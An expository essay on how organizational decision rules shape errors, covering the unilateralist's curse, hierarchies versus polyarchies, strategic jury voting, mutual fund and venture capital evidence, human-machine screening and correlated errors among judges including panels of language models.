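The members of a polyarchy can make too many false acceptances even if none of them seeks private profit. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all care only about the common good, and any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. In one example, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

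Another example is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly expecting them to do little harm, and they became the country's most hated pest.

In the model, each of N agents estimates an initiative's value with an independent error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is V and the errors have cumulative distribution F, the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − F(−V)^N. This is the formula for a polyarchy's false acceptances with a cut-off of zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

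The agents' estimates are unbiased, and their average becomes more accurate as the group grows. But the highest estimate, which decides whether anyone acts, tends to rise further above the truth. Auction theorists call a similar problem the winner's curse. The highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so experienced bidders bid less than their estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best cut-off for different numbers of agents, assuming that the true values of initiatives are themselves normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best cut-off is 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

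An agent who sees an estimate of 1 and knows nothing about the others' estimates should expect the initiative to be worth 0.5, since large estimates are partly luck. But the agent's choice matters only if none of the other three acts, which means they all saw estimates below their cut-off. In that case, the initiative's expected value is about zero.

With four agents and a true value of −1, raising the cut-off from 0 to 1 reduces the chance of a false acceptance from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the same change reduces the chance of a correct acceptance only from 99.9% to 94%. Several agents can therefore be cautious and still accept most good initiatives, because an initiative needs to convince only one of them.

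The selection externality does not arise when agents care only about the result and not about who acts. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that if identical agents share the same goals and adopt the best common strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone, which makes the strategy a Nash equilibrium. The best common strategy for profit-seeking firms lacks this property because each firm gains by taking a good project from the other.

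### When anyone can block

The same problem occurs in reverse when any one agent can spoil an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he was not released. They also cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest but unusually pessimistic estimate of what a resolution would do.

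This case corresponds to a hierarchy. The most pessimistic agent decides, so good initiatives fail too often. The remedy is also reversed, so under the same assumptions, each of four agents should veto an initiative only if they estimate its value to be below −1.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which agents in these situations should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to offset the curse. They describe three ways to follow it.

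The agents could share their evidence and reasoning, but this may be slow, and it is self-defeating when releasing the information is the dangerous step. They could adjust their estimates using the calculation above, but few people can do the mathematics, and the number of agents in a real decision is rarely known. Or they could keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act.

Even an arbitrary form of deference helps. If five agents agree that only the tallest will decide, the chance of falsely accepting an initiative with a true value of −1 falls from 58% to 16%. A majority vote reduces it to 3%. If the agents can't hold a vote, each can try to predict what the result would be.

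Organizations have done something similar. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should take part in a vote. If only those able to act may vote, the result may lean towards action, since others may never have acquired the ability because they thought the idea was bad. There is also a case for excluding some who could act. If four of five nations agree to abide by a vote on geoengineering and the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth influence the others.

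### Objections to conformity

Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among them.

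They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have backed Ellsberg. They also suggest that other pressures, such as deference to authority, once discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have brought it closer to the right level.

This last reply limits how the principle can be applied. The model's agents start with a cut-off of zero. If four people already hold back until their estimates exceed 1 because they fear punishment, they are using the best cut-off, and more restraint would do harm. Anyone applying the principle therefore needs to know how cautious people already are, which can't be learned from the model.

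*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are usually too cautious about acting alone. It attributes this to loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and it favours arguing about specific harms over appealing to a general rule. Its examples of good unilateral action include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. But Petrov refused to pass the alarm upwards, so his case is evidence for letting one person block an action rather than start one.

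One reader of the post suggested separating belief from action: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Another pointed out that the model assumes people share an idea of the common good. Galileo and the Catholic Church did not, and perhaps Ellsberg and the officials who kept the papers secret did not either.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing are designed to catch such dangers. The researcher is in effect the lowest level of a hierarchy and can use a lenient cut-off. Armstrong would reserve special caution for rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies, which lack such later checks, and he thinks future artificial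 intelligence belongs to all three categories.

Another LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that the curse applies only to agents who take their own impressions at face value. In its model, each agent receives a good or bad signal. Acting on every good signal is not an equilibrium, because an agent who expected the others to do so would infer from their inaction that they had all seen bad signals. But if everyone reasoned this way and never acted, agents would learn nothing from each other's inaction and would again have reason to act, so in equilibrium they randomize whether to act.

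If fifteen agents each get a signal that is right 75% of the time, and both kinds of error are equally bad, an agent with a favorable signal should act about 15% of the time. The group then takes 43% of bad opportunities, compared with 99% if every agent followed its signal, but it also misses 18% of good ones. A majority vote would make each mistake less than 2% of the time.

A commenter asked whether the post supported Bostrom and colleagues rather than rebutting them. The author agreed that rational adjustment is one of the remedies they propose, and said the post was correcting informal versions of the argument. The numbers also support Bostrom and colleagues' wider case, since even perfectly rational agents do much worse acting separately than voting.

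### Jurors who vote against their evidence

Strategic reasoning can also undo the protection that a veto provides. Suppose a jury must be unanimous to convict, and convicting an innocent defendant counts as a false acceptance. If the evidence misleads each juror independently 25% of the time, twelve jurors who vote honestly will convict an innocent defendant about once in 17 million trials.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who consider when their votes matter. If a conviction requires all twelve votes, a vote to acquit changes the verdict only when the other eleven jurors vote to convict. If those eleven vote according to their own evidence, they have all seen evidence of guilt, which outweighs one juror's evidence of innocence, so that juror should also vote to convict. But if every juror voted to convict regardless of the evidence, the other eleven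 votes would provide no information about guilt. In equilibrium, jurors whose evidence suggests innocence therefore vote to convict only some of the time.

Suppose each juror can veto a conviction, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and jurors consider both errors equally bad. In a jury of twelve, a juror with evidence of innocence then votes guilty 82% of the time. The jury convicts 17% of innocent defendants and acquits 43% of guilty ones. The rate of wrongful conviction is only 11% with three jurors and rises towards 19% as more are added.

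The size of the effect depends on how jurors weigh wrong convictions against wrong acquittals. If they require 90% confidence before they want to convict, very large juries convict 0.7% of innocent defendants but acquit 81% of guilty ones.

Strategic voting can lower the average error rate. Under unanimity, twelve honest jurors would acquit 97% of guilty defendants, and their error rate, averaged across innocent and guilty defendants, would be 48%, compared with 30% for strategic jurors. The unanimity rule is the main cause of these errors. If seven votes out of twelve were enough to convict, honest jurors would convict 1.4% of the innocent and acquit 5.4% of the guilty, and none would gain by voting differently.

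Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objects that the model leaves out mistrials and discussion. In many courts, a lone vote to acquit leads to a hung jury and perhaps a new trial, so a juror who doubts the defendant's guilt doesn't have to choose between conviction and freedom. Jurors who talk before voting can also learn what the others saw without guessing from their votes. In a 1997 version of the paper, Coughlan identified conditions under which adding either feature to the model makes honest voting an equilibrium, and found that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. A veto can therefore still protect against wrongful convictions when jurors are strategic, but only with the right procedures. However, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli and colleagues, 2000) found that many people in laboratory juries voted to convict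 against their own evidence when the verdict had to be unanimous.

### When honest voting is best

Sah and Stiglitz considered strategic voting ten years before Feddersen and Pesendorfer. They found that if pG is at least 0.5, pB is at most 0.5, and the two are not both 0.5, a committee member should approve after a favourable signal and reject after an unfavourable one, whatever the other members do. The managers in the example meet this condition, with pG at 0.8 and pB at 0.3.

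However, the proof compares honest voting only with its opposite, approving after bad signals and rejecting after good ones. Sah and Stiglitz left out members who approve everything, because an organization that set its members' rules would do better to save the expense of such members by making the committee smaller. But jurors can't shrink the jury, and those in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model are tempted to approve regardless of the evidence.

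In the example, suppose half the products are good and three managers must all approve. If the first two approve honestly and the third has an unfavourable signal, the product is still good with probability 67%. The third manager should approve it anyway, and the firm then earns $0.275 million per product, the same as with a hierarchy of two, instead of $0.2425 million. With a two-of-three rule, each manager does best to vote honestly if the others do. In general, honest voting is an equilibrium when the rule requires the number of approvals that would be best if everyone voted honestly.

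### How inventors respond to the new standards

The managers' choice of cut-offs also changes which ideas inventors find worth proposing. When independent managers set their own cut-offs, the hierarchy is 4.1 times as likely to accept a good idea as a bad one, down from about seven times. The polyarchy is 2.7 times as likely, up from just under two. An inventor who earns only when an idea is accepted still has more reason to be selective when facing the hierarchy, but the difference is much smaller.

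Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy must also offer larger rewards for accepted projects than a polyarchy to get the same effort, because it accepts fewer of them. Its bonus for a good idea would have to be 50% larger than the polyarchy's under the original standard, but only 14% larger under the new cut-offs.

Sah and Stiglitz doubt that paying inventors according to what their ideas earn would work well, because nobody learns what a rejected idea would have earned, and the profits of an accepted one come late and depend on much that the inventor can't control. Inventors may also want acceptance for its prestige.

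In the example with limited errors, the polyarchy can attract better ideas. When only 20% of products are good, both structures reject every bad one, but the polyarchy accepts 75% of the good ones and the hierarchy 50%. If inventors receive a fee for each submission as well as a bonus, they have more reason to look for good ideas under the polyarchy. When 70% are good, both structures accept every good product, but the polyarchy accepts three times as many bad ones, so the hierarchy attracts the better mix of ideas.

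Sah and Stiglitz did not work out the cut-offs for managers who anticipate this. If inventors earn most of their income from bonuses, such managers might set stricter standards than those above, rejecting some good products now so that inventors bring them fewer bad ones later.

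## What real organizations and experiments show

### A test with mutual funds

To test these predictions, a researcher has to know which projects an organization turned down and how they would have performed. Few organizations keep such records, but mutual funds must disclose their holdings every quarter, and stock prices show how the shares they passed over performed. Csaszar used these data to run the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's model, on 609 US stock funds that made 153,457 purchases over ten quarters, from late 2004 to early 2007.

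He inferred each fund's structure from the research firm Morningstar's description of its management. If several managers each ran part of the portfolio on their own, he classed the fund as decentralized, since any one of them could add a stock, as in a polyarchy. If a team decided together, he classed the fund as centralized and assumed that everyone had to agree, as in a hierarchy. The remaining funds had one manager. A research assistant who classified the funds separately agreed with him on 96% of them.

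To measure mistakes, Csaszar listed the stocks each fund could plausibly have bought, which he defined as those it had held at some point in the last seven quarters. A stock counted as good if its return in the next quarter was at least the average for the list. He separately added up the losses on the bad stocks a fund bought and the gains on the good stocks it did not buy. He compared both totals with those of 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from the same list.

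Suppose the six stocks on a list return −5%, −2%, −1%, 1%, 3% and 4%, and the fund buys the second, the third and the last. Its bad purchases lose 3 points, and it misses gains of 4 points. A random choice of three stocks would on average lose 4 points and miss 4. So the fund avoided bad stocks better than chance but was no better at finding good ones. Csaszar expressed such differences in standard deviations, with a higher score meaning a larger error.

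| Structure | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | False rejection score | False acceptance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| One manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Decentralized | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Csaszar found that decentralized funds scored 0.15 to 0.17 lower than centralized ones on false rejections and 0.15 to 0.18 higher on false acceptances, depending on which other characteristics he controlled for. Funds with one manager fell in between, but did not differ significantly from the centralized ones. Structure had no significant effect on errors in selling. Fund managers told Csaszar that they think carefully about purchases, while sales are often semi-automatic, so one would expect this result if structure affects errors through people's judgments.

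The error scores are less direct evidence than they seem, because the random portfolios contain as many stocks as the fund bought. With the number fixed, replacing a bad stock with a good one reduces both mistakes, so only the size of the gains and losses can make one score improve while the other worsens. The decentralized funds evidently bought stocks with more extreme returns in both directions. The effect Sah and Stiglitz predicted is clearer in the number of purchases. No type of fund picked stocks noticeably better than chance overall. A fund that buys 26 stocks instead of 16 from the same list, without choosing any better, will buy more bad ones and miss fewer good ones.

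### What the fund data leave open

For each structure, the two scores add up to roughly zero. Missing a gain of $1 costs a fund as much as losing $1, so none of the structures had an advantage in returns. Csaszar suggests that this is why most funds choose the cheapest arrangement, a single manager. His data therefore support a claim about which mistakes each structure makes, but not about which structure is better.

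The classification has weaknesses too. Csaszar observed each fund's structure only once, in December 2007, after the purchases he studied. This probably matters little, since only 4 of 500 funds in a Morningstar guide changed structure that year. A more serious problem is that many descriptions named several managers without explaining how they reached decisions, and he assumed that those teams required consensus. He also dropped the few funds with a rule between the two extremes, so the study does not test majority committees.

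Funds also weren't assigned to structures at random. *Horses for Courses* (2017) presents a model in which the most able managers choose to run funds alone, which hides the benefits of teamwork. In its data, team-managed funds performed better than single-manager funds with the same characteristics. Patel and Sarkissian (2017), in *To Group or Not to Group?*, found that two widely used databases often disagree with official filings about who manages a fund. Errors in the databases had led earlier researchers to underestimate the effect of teams on returns by up to half a percentage point.

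Xia (2022), in *Essays on Mutual Fund Performance and Predictability*, reports a study with Patel and Sarkissian that used prospectuses from 2012 to 2016 to identify mutual fund teams with a lead manager, such as one with "final authority" over decisions. About 39% of the yearly observations involved such a team. Risk-adjusted returns at these funds were 0.51 to 0.75 percentage points a year lower than at funds run by teams of equals, and controlling for other fund characteristics did not shrink the gap. The gap ranged from 0.44 points in teams of two to 1.13 points in teams of four. Funds with lead managers also spread their money more widely and took less fund-specific risk, so the leaders do not seem to have made bolder bets.

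Xia's comparison is closer to one judge against several than to a hierarchy against a polyarchy, so it isn't good evidence against hierarchies. A lead manager with final authority is a single screen with advisers, not a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. The teams of equals may include some that require everyone's agreement and others whose members each buy stocks independently.

The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Xia found that funds were more likely to drop the lead-manager structure after poor returns, so performance affects structure as well as the other way round.

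### The same task in different structures

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of self-selection. In *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien asked people to accept or reject images of a red circle on a line. Large circles and those far to the right were usually good, but participants had to learn this by trial and error. After 100 practice rounds alone, they made 200 decisions for money. Some continued alone, while others worked in pairs under a hierarchy or a polyarchy, with about fifteen pairs in each. Half the images were good, and accepting a bad one cost as much as accepting a good one earned.

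| Arrangement | Good images rejected | Bad images accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 16.0% | 17.8% | 83.1% |
| Hierarchy, fixed order | 30.0% | 7.7% | 81.4% |
| Hierarchy, random order | 28.9% | 7.8% | 81.6% |
| Polyarchy, random order, separate pay | 5.4% | 30.0% | 82.7% |
| Polyarchy, random order, shared pay | 3.6% | 30.8% | 82.4% |
| Polyarchy, fixed order, shared pay | 6.0% | 36.0% | 78.9% |

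These results are the clearest confirmation that structure shifts errors in the predicted direction. Both hierarchies rejected nearly twice as many good images as a lone judge did and accepted fewer than half as many bad ones. The polyarchies rejected fewer good images and accepted more bad ones than a lone judge did.

Sah and Stiglitz's prediction about cut-offs did much worse. Members of a hierarchy should have become more lenient and members of a polyarchy stricter, especially when they shared their pay. But their cut-offs barely moved, and paying them separately or together made almost no difference. With the best cut-offs, pairs with shared pay would have decided correctly 85.7% of the time, but the pairs were no more accurate than someone working alone.

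Christensen and colleagues found signs that people made less effort when they always went first or always went second. The researchers suggest that a fixed role makes it easier to see how to leave the work to a partner, while people whose roles keep changing act as if they were deciding alone. So organizations might get more predictable judgments by rotating people's roles.

The evidence for this is mixed. A fixed order reduced accuracy in the polyarchy with shared pay, from 82.4% to 78.9%, but made almost no difference in the hierarchy. The researchers also compared individual error rates with those of lone judges, which exaggerates the loss of effort. In a hierarchy, the only bad images the second judge sees are those that fooled the first, and these are harder to judge than average.

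### Votes that respond to the rule

In other settings people do adjust. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson believed it was missing good startups because it required too many partners to agree. It changed its rule so that one yes vote was enough, and the partners became much less willing to vote yes. Piezunka and Schilke tell this story in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* and report ten experiments on the effect.

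In one experiment, 140 business students, working in teams of three to five, voted on nine startups modelled on real companies. A team gained two points for investing in a company that had succeeded and lost one for investing in one that had failed. Students approved an average of 2.86 startups when one vote was enough to invest and 3.89 when two were required. In another experiment, with 351 people, the average rose from 3.74 approvals under a one-vote rule to 4.22 under a two-vote rule and 4.65 under a three-vote rule.

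The participants seem to have reasoned somewhat like the strategic jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. In an experiment with a one-vote rule, Piezunka and Schilke asked some participants to write, before voting, about a case in which the team invested only because of their own yes vote. These participants approved 3.45 startups on average, compared with 3.84 among those who wrote about something else. The voting rule had less effect when teams discussed the startups first, and no detectable effect on votes about companies that participants believed they knew better than their teammates did.

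These adjustments may offset much of the effect of changing the rule. Among 50 teams, those with the one-vote rule made more investments than those with the two-vote rule, as predicted, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The sample is too small to show that the rule made no difference. Still, a firm that lowers its threshold should expect fewer extra approvals than the formulas with fixed probabilities predict.

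It is unclear why these participants changed their standards when those in the image experiment did not. It may be because a startup's prospects are more uncertain than the size of a circle, or because Piezunka and Schilke showed their teams examples of how the votes would combine. Their samples were also larger, so they could detect smaller changes. Real managers may respond in yet another way. Christensen and colleagues cite work by Reitzig and Maciejovsky, who found that mid-level managers sent fewer ideas up when the hierarchy above them was steeper, whereas Sah and Stiglitz's model of cut-offs predicts that they would send more.

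### One champion for a startup

The break-even rule implies that the better structure depends on the portfolio, but neither the fund study nor the image experiment tested this. In the image experiment, half the images were good, the stakes were equal, and a lone judge was about as likely to reject a good image as to accept a bad one. As the model predicts for those conditions, the hierarchy and the polyarchy were worth almost the same.

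Venture capital is a better place to look for a difference, because a few startups can earn enough to pay for many failures. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) found that a "substantial share" of prominent US venture capital firms let one partner commit the whole partnership to an early-stage investment but required a majority or unanimity for later-stage deals. *Catching outliers*, the version accepted by the *Journal of Finance*, reports the firms' explanation that they want to "catch outliers".

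In their model, each partner gets a signal about a different aspect of a startup, such as its technology or its market. An exceptional company may be outstanding in one respect and flawed in another, so the partners will often disagree about it. If returns have a long enough tail of huge successes, the firm does best to let one partner who champions a startup approve the investment. Otherwise it should require more agreement.

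The same conclusion follows from Sah and Stiglitz's rule for split decisions. Suppose a firm's partners disagree about twenty startups, of which nineteen lose the whole stake and one returns fifty times its stake. Investing equally in all twenty makes a profit of 30 stakes. At a later stage, when a company can return at most three times the stake, investing in twenty with the same success rate would lose at least 17 stakes.

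The firms' behaviour fits the theory, but it does not show that their rule earns them more money. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) comes closer to testing that, using three years of internal records from a large startup accelerator, a programme that invests in young companies and trains their founders. The records cover more than 7,000 applicants and 18,500 individual scores, including scores for applicants the accelerator rejected.

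The judges often disagreed. If the firm had screened applicants by their lowest initial score, as a hierarchy would, almost half of the startups it eventually backed might not have reached the first interview.

Fitzgerald and Ray then estimated how the firm would have done under other rules. Consensus rules were better on average at picking strong startups. A champion rule gave much more variable results and may have been better at finding exceptional ones. These results fit Malenko and colleagues' account, but they do not settle which rule earns more, because that depends on rare successes, and three years of applicants may include very few.

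The comparison also assumes that judges would have given the same scores under another rule. Piezunka and Schilke's results make this doubtful.

When the judges scored applications alone, they gave 8–11% higher scores at the first stage to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling. This preference was much weaker when they interviewed founders together and talked afterwards, and they also selected better companies this way. Sah and Stiglitz's models leave out this benefit of discussion.

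### A machine as one of the judges

A machine can also serve as a screen. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a procedure in which a person and a machine judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person makes the final decision.

The result is always the majority view among the two people and the machine, so this is a two-of-three committee that stops as soon as two members agree. If each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

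h² + 2h(1 − h)m

The first term is the chance that both people are right. The second is the chance that they disagree and the machine is right. The formula for a majority of three people is the same with h in place of m, so the machine improves on a third person whenever it is more accurate than a person.

Suppose each person is right 75% of the time. A majority vote of three people is right 84% of the time and takes an average of 2.4 judgments per case if voting stops once two agree. Replacing one person with an equally accurate machine keeps the accuracy the same but cuts human judgments to 1.4 per case. If the machine is right 85% of the time, the vote's accuracy rises to 88%, which is better than the machine alone.

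The two people stop adding accuracy once the machine is right more than 90% of the time. They can overrule it only when both disagree with it, and when they agree with each other, they are right only 90% of the time.

Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets of 52 to 1,000 cases each: two on skin cancer diagnosis, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on deepfake videos and one on whether offenders would be arrested again. Most of the machines were image classifiers or statistical models, and one was a large language model. In every dataset, the procedure was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and it needed 28–44% fewer human judgments. It also outperformed majority votes of fifteen people.

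But the machine alone was even more accurate in all six. People's decisions were correlated, so two people who agreed provided less evidence than the formula assumes. Berger and colleagues therefore argue for keeping people involved partly on grounds of accountability, because at least one person approves every final decision.

The procedure also gives an organization more control over the two kinds of error. The machine estimates the probability that, for example, a mole is malignant, and the organization chooses how high that estimate must be to count as a vote for "malignant". If the threshold is 0, the machine always votes "malignant", so one person's vote is enough and the two people form a polyarchy. If the threshold is 1, the machine never votes "malignant", so both people must, as in a hierarchy. Thresholds in between give a range of compromises, and in every dataset at least one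 of them produced fewer errors of both kinds than a majority of three people.

An organization can therefore change its balance of errors without hiring anyone or asking its staff to adopt a new standard. But the staff may not keep their old standard under the new arrangement. Berger and colleagues combined judgments that people had made separately and without machine backup. A doctor who knows that a colleague will step in whenever the machine's result differs from hers may judge differently, or less carefully, than one who decides alone.

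## What happens when judges share their errors

The formulas so far assume that judges make mistakes independently. If two managers tend to be wrong about the same products, requiring both to approve protects the firm less than those formulas predict. *Error correlation* is the degree to which judges make mistakes on the same projects.

### Five judges who sometimes copy

Suppose five screens review every project. With probability c, one of them forms a judgment and the other four copy it. Otherwise all five judge independently. Each screen still approves a project with probability p, so nobody's own error rates change. But the chance that a hierarchy accepts the project rises from p⁵ to

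c·p + (1 − c)·p⁵

and the chance that a polyarchy accepts it falls from 1 − (1 − p)⁵ to

c·p + (1 − c)·[1 − (1 − p)⁵]

In this model, c is also the correlation between any two screens' votes on projects of the same quality. With the example's managers, whose pG is 0.8 and pB is 0.3, copying has these effects:

| Rule | Good accepted, c = 0 | Good accepted, c = 0.5 | Bad accepted, c = 0 | Bad accepted, c = 0.5 |
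|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five (hierarchy) | 33% | 56% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Any three of five | 94% | 87% | 16% | 23% |
| Any one (polyarchy) | 99.97% | 90% | 83% | 57% |

A firm that requires five signatures wants to keep bad products out, but copying raises its false acceptances from 0.2% to 15%. A polyarchy is meant to avoid rejecting good products, but with copying it rejects 10% of them instead of almost none. Copying also reduces the error each structure is prone to, so the hierarchy accepts more good products and the polyarchy accepts fewer bad ones. At c = 1, all three rules accept 80% of good products and 30% of bad ones, the same as a single manager.

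Long hierarchies are very sensitive to shared errors. If the managers copy only one time in twenty, the hierarchy's false acceptance rate rises sevenfold, to 1.7%. Adding levels can't bring the rate below c·pB.

Copying moves the value of every structure towards that of a lone judge, so structures that did worse than a lone judge improve. With half the products good and equal stakes, a lone judge is worth 0.25 per product. The hierarchy of five rises from 0.163 to 0.206 and the polyarchy from 0.084 to 0.167, while the majority falls from 0.390 to 0.320.

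Extra managers add less when they copy, so the best committee is smaller. When each review costs 0.01, the firm should have eight managers if they judge independently, but only six if they copy half the time. At 0.03, it should have three if they judge independently, or one if they copy.

Correlation can also change which structure is better if it differs between good and bad projects. Two screens disagree about a project with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − c). If cG and cB are the correlations on good and bad projects, a polyarchy of two earns more than a hierarchy of two when

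a·g·pG(1 − pG)(1 − cG) > (1 − a)·l·pB(1 − pB)(1 − cB)

If cG and cB are equal, the new factors cancel and the original rule applies. In the example, the two sides were 0.08 and 0.105, so the hierarchy was better. If cG is 0.3 and cB is 0.5, they become 0.056 and 0.0525, and the polyarchy is slightly better, because requiring a second approval stops fewer bad products when both managers are fooled by the same ones.

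### A shared part in every judgment

Outright copying is a crude picture of how judges come to agree. More often, each judgment is partly shared and partly the judge's own. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, put this into Sah and Stiglitz's framework. In their model, one can think of each judge as having some level of doubt about a project:

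Zᵢ = √ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·εᵢ

Here W is a doubt that all the judges share, and εᵢ is judge i's own doubt. Both follow a standard normal distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is Φ. Judge i approves if Zᵢ is at most Φ⁻¹(p), so each judge still approves with probability p. The correlation ρ runs from 0, for independent judges, to 1, for judges who always agree.

In a very large committee, the private doubts cancel out. Half the members are more doubtful than the shared part alone would make them, and half are less. The majority therefore approves a project whenever √ρ·W is below Φ⁻¹(p), and it wrongly rejects a good one with probability

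Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

The same formula gives the chance of accepting a bad project if p is a judge's chance of correctly rejecting it. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among infinitely many judges gets the following share of decisions wrong:

| Correlation ρ | Errors of an infinite majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 20% |

When the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.6, adding an unlimited number of judges reduces the error only from 20% to 14%. A majority vote among infinitely many of the example's managers would reject 14% of good products and accept 25% of bad ones, for a value of 0.306. Requiring 60% approval instead of half would raise the value to 0.311, which is still lower than the 0.34 achieved by a majority vote among three independent managers.

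The two models give different results for very long hierarchies. In Li and Hai's model, a hierarchy that keeps growing eventually rejects everything, as it does with independent judges, because some judge's private doubt will be large enough to reject any product. In the copying model, a hierarchy of any length still accepts at least 15% of bad products at c = 0.5. Which model is more accurate depends on how often all the judges fail together.

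### How many judges a panel is worth

A simple formula converts correlation into a number of judges. If k judges average their scores, and the errors in those scores have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. An average of m independent scores has an error variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the panel's effective size. However many judges sit on the panel, it can't exceed 1/ρ.

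Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the formula to biases, the errors that stay with a judge from one decision to the next. Twelve judges whose biases are correlated at 0.9 reduce bias only as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging still shrinks their random errors to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel is much more consistent than a single judge but hardly less biased, so its members may understandably feel more confident than they should.

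Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective size of a panel of nine language models from seven families, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people had also given an answer, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

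The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best model alone beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. For six of the nine models, removing just that model would have made the panel more accurate.

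Kohli also divided the items by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the lost accuracy. The models therefore do not seem to have failed merely because some items were hard for everyone. Even if they had, it would make little difference to the design of a committee, since its members would still be wrong together.

People's errors seem less alike. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same items. But the comparison favors people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave. Kohli also drew the ten answers at random from all the answers people gave, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

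### What unanimous approval means

If judges are independent, each additional approval makes a project more likely to be good. In the example, with equal numbers of good and bad products, a product that all five managers approve has a 99.3% chance of being good. If four managers approve it and one rejects it, the chance is 93.5%.

If the managers copy half the time, a four-to-one vote becomes better evidence than a unanimous vote that a product is good. A single dissent proves that nobody copied, so a product approved four to one is still good with probability 93.5%. Unanimous approval may reflect only one manager's opinion, so the probability falls to 79%. If only 10% of products are good, these probabilities drop to 62% and 29%, and the firm should launch a product after a four-to-one vote but not after a unanimous one. No k-of-n rule allows this, because any such rule that accepts four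 approvals also accepts five.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in police identity parades. In its example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt is 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect, but only 52% when thirteen do, because so much agreement suggests the parade was biased.

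Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if every judge found him guilty. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule. Sentencing had to wait until the next day in the hope that somebody would find a new argument for the defence, and a court without a dissenter was presumably unlikely to find one.

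In Li and Hai's model, the reversal also requires judges' errors to be more correlated on bad projects than on good ones. Near-unanimity can then weaken the case for a project, because almost complete agreement is more common among highly correlated judges. If errors are equally correlated on good and bad projects, each extra approval always strengthens the case. Suppose half the products are good, and the errors of a very large committee of the example's managers have a correlation of 0.3 on good products and 0.7 on bad ones. A product with 93% approval then has an 87% probability of being good, but this falls to 75% at 99% approval and 33% at 99.9%.

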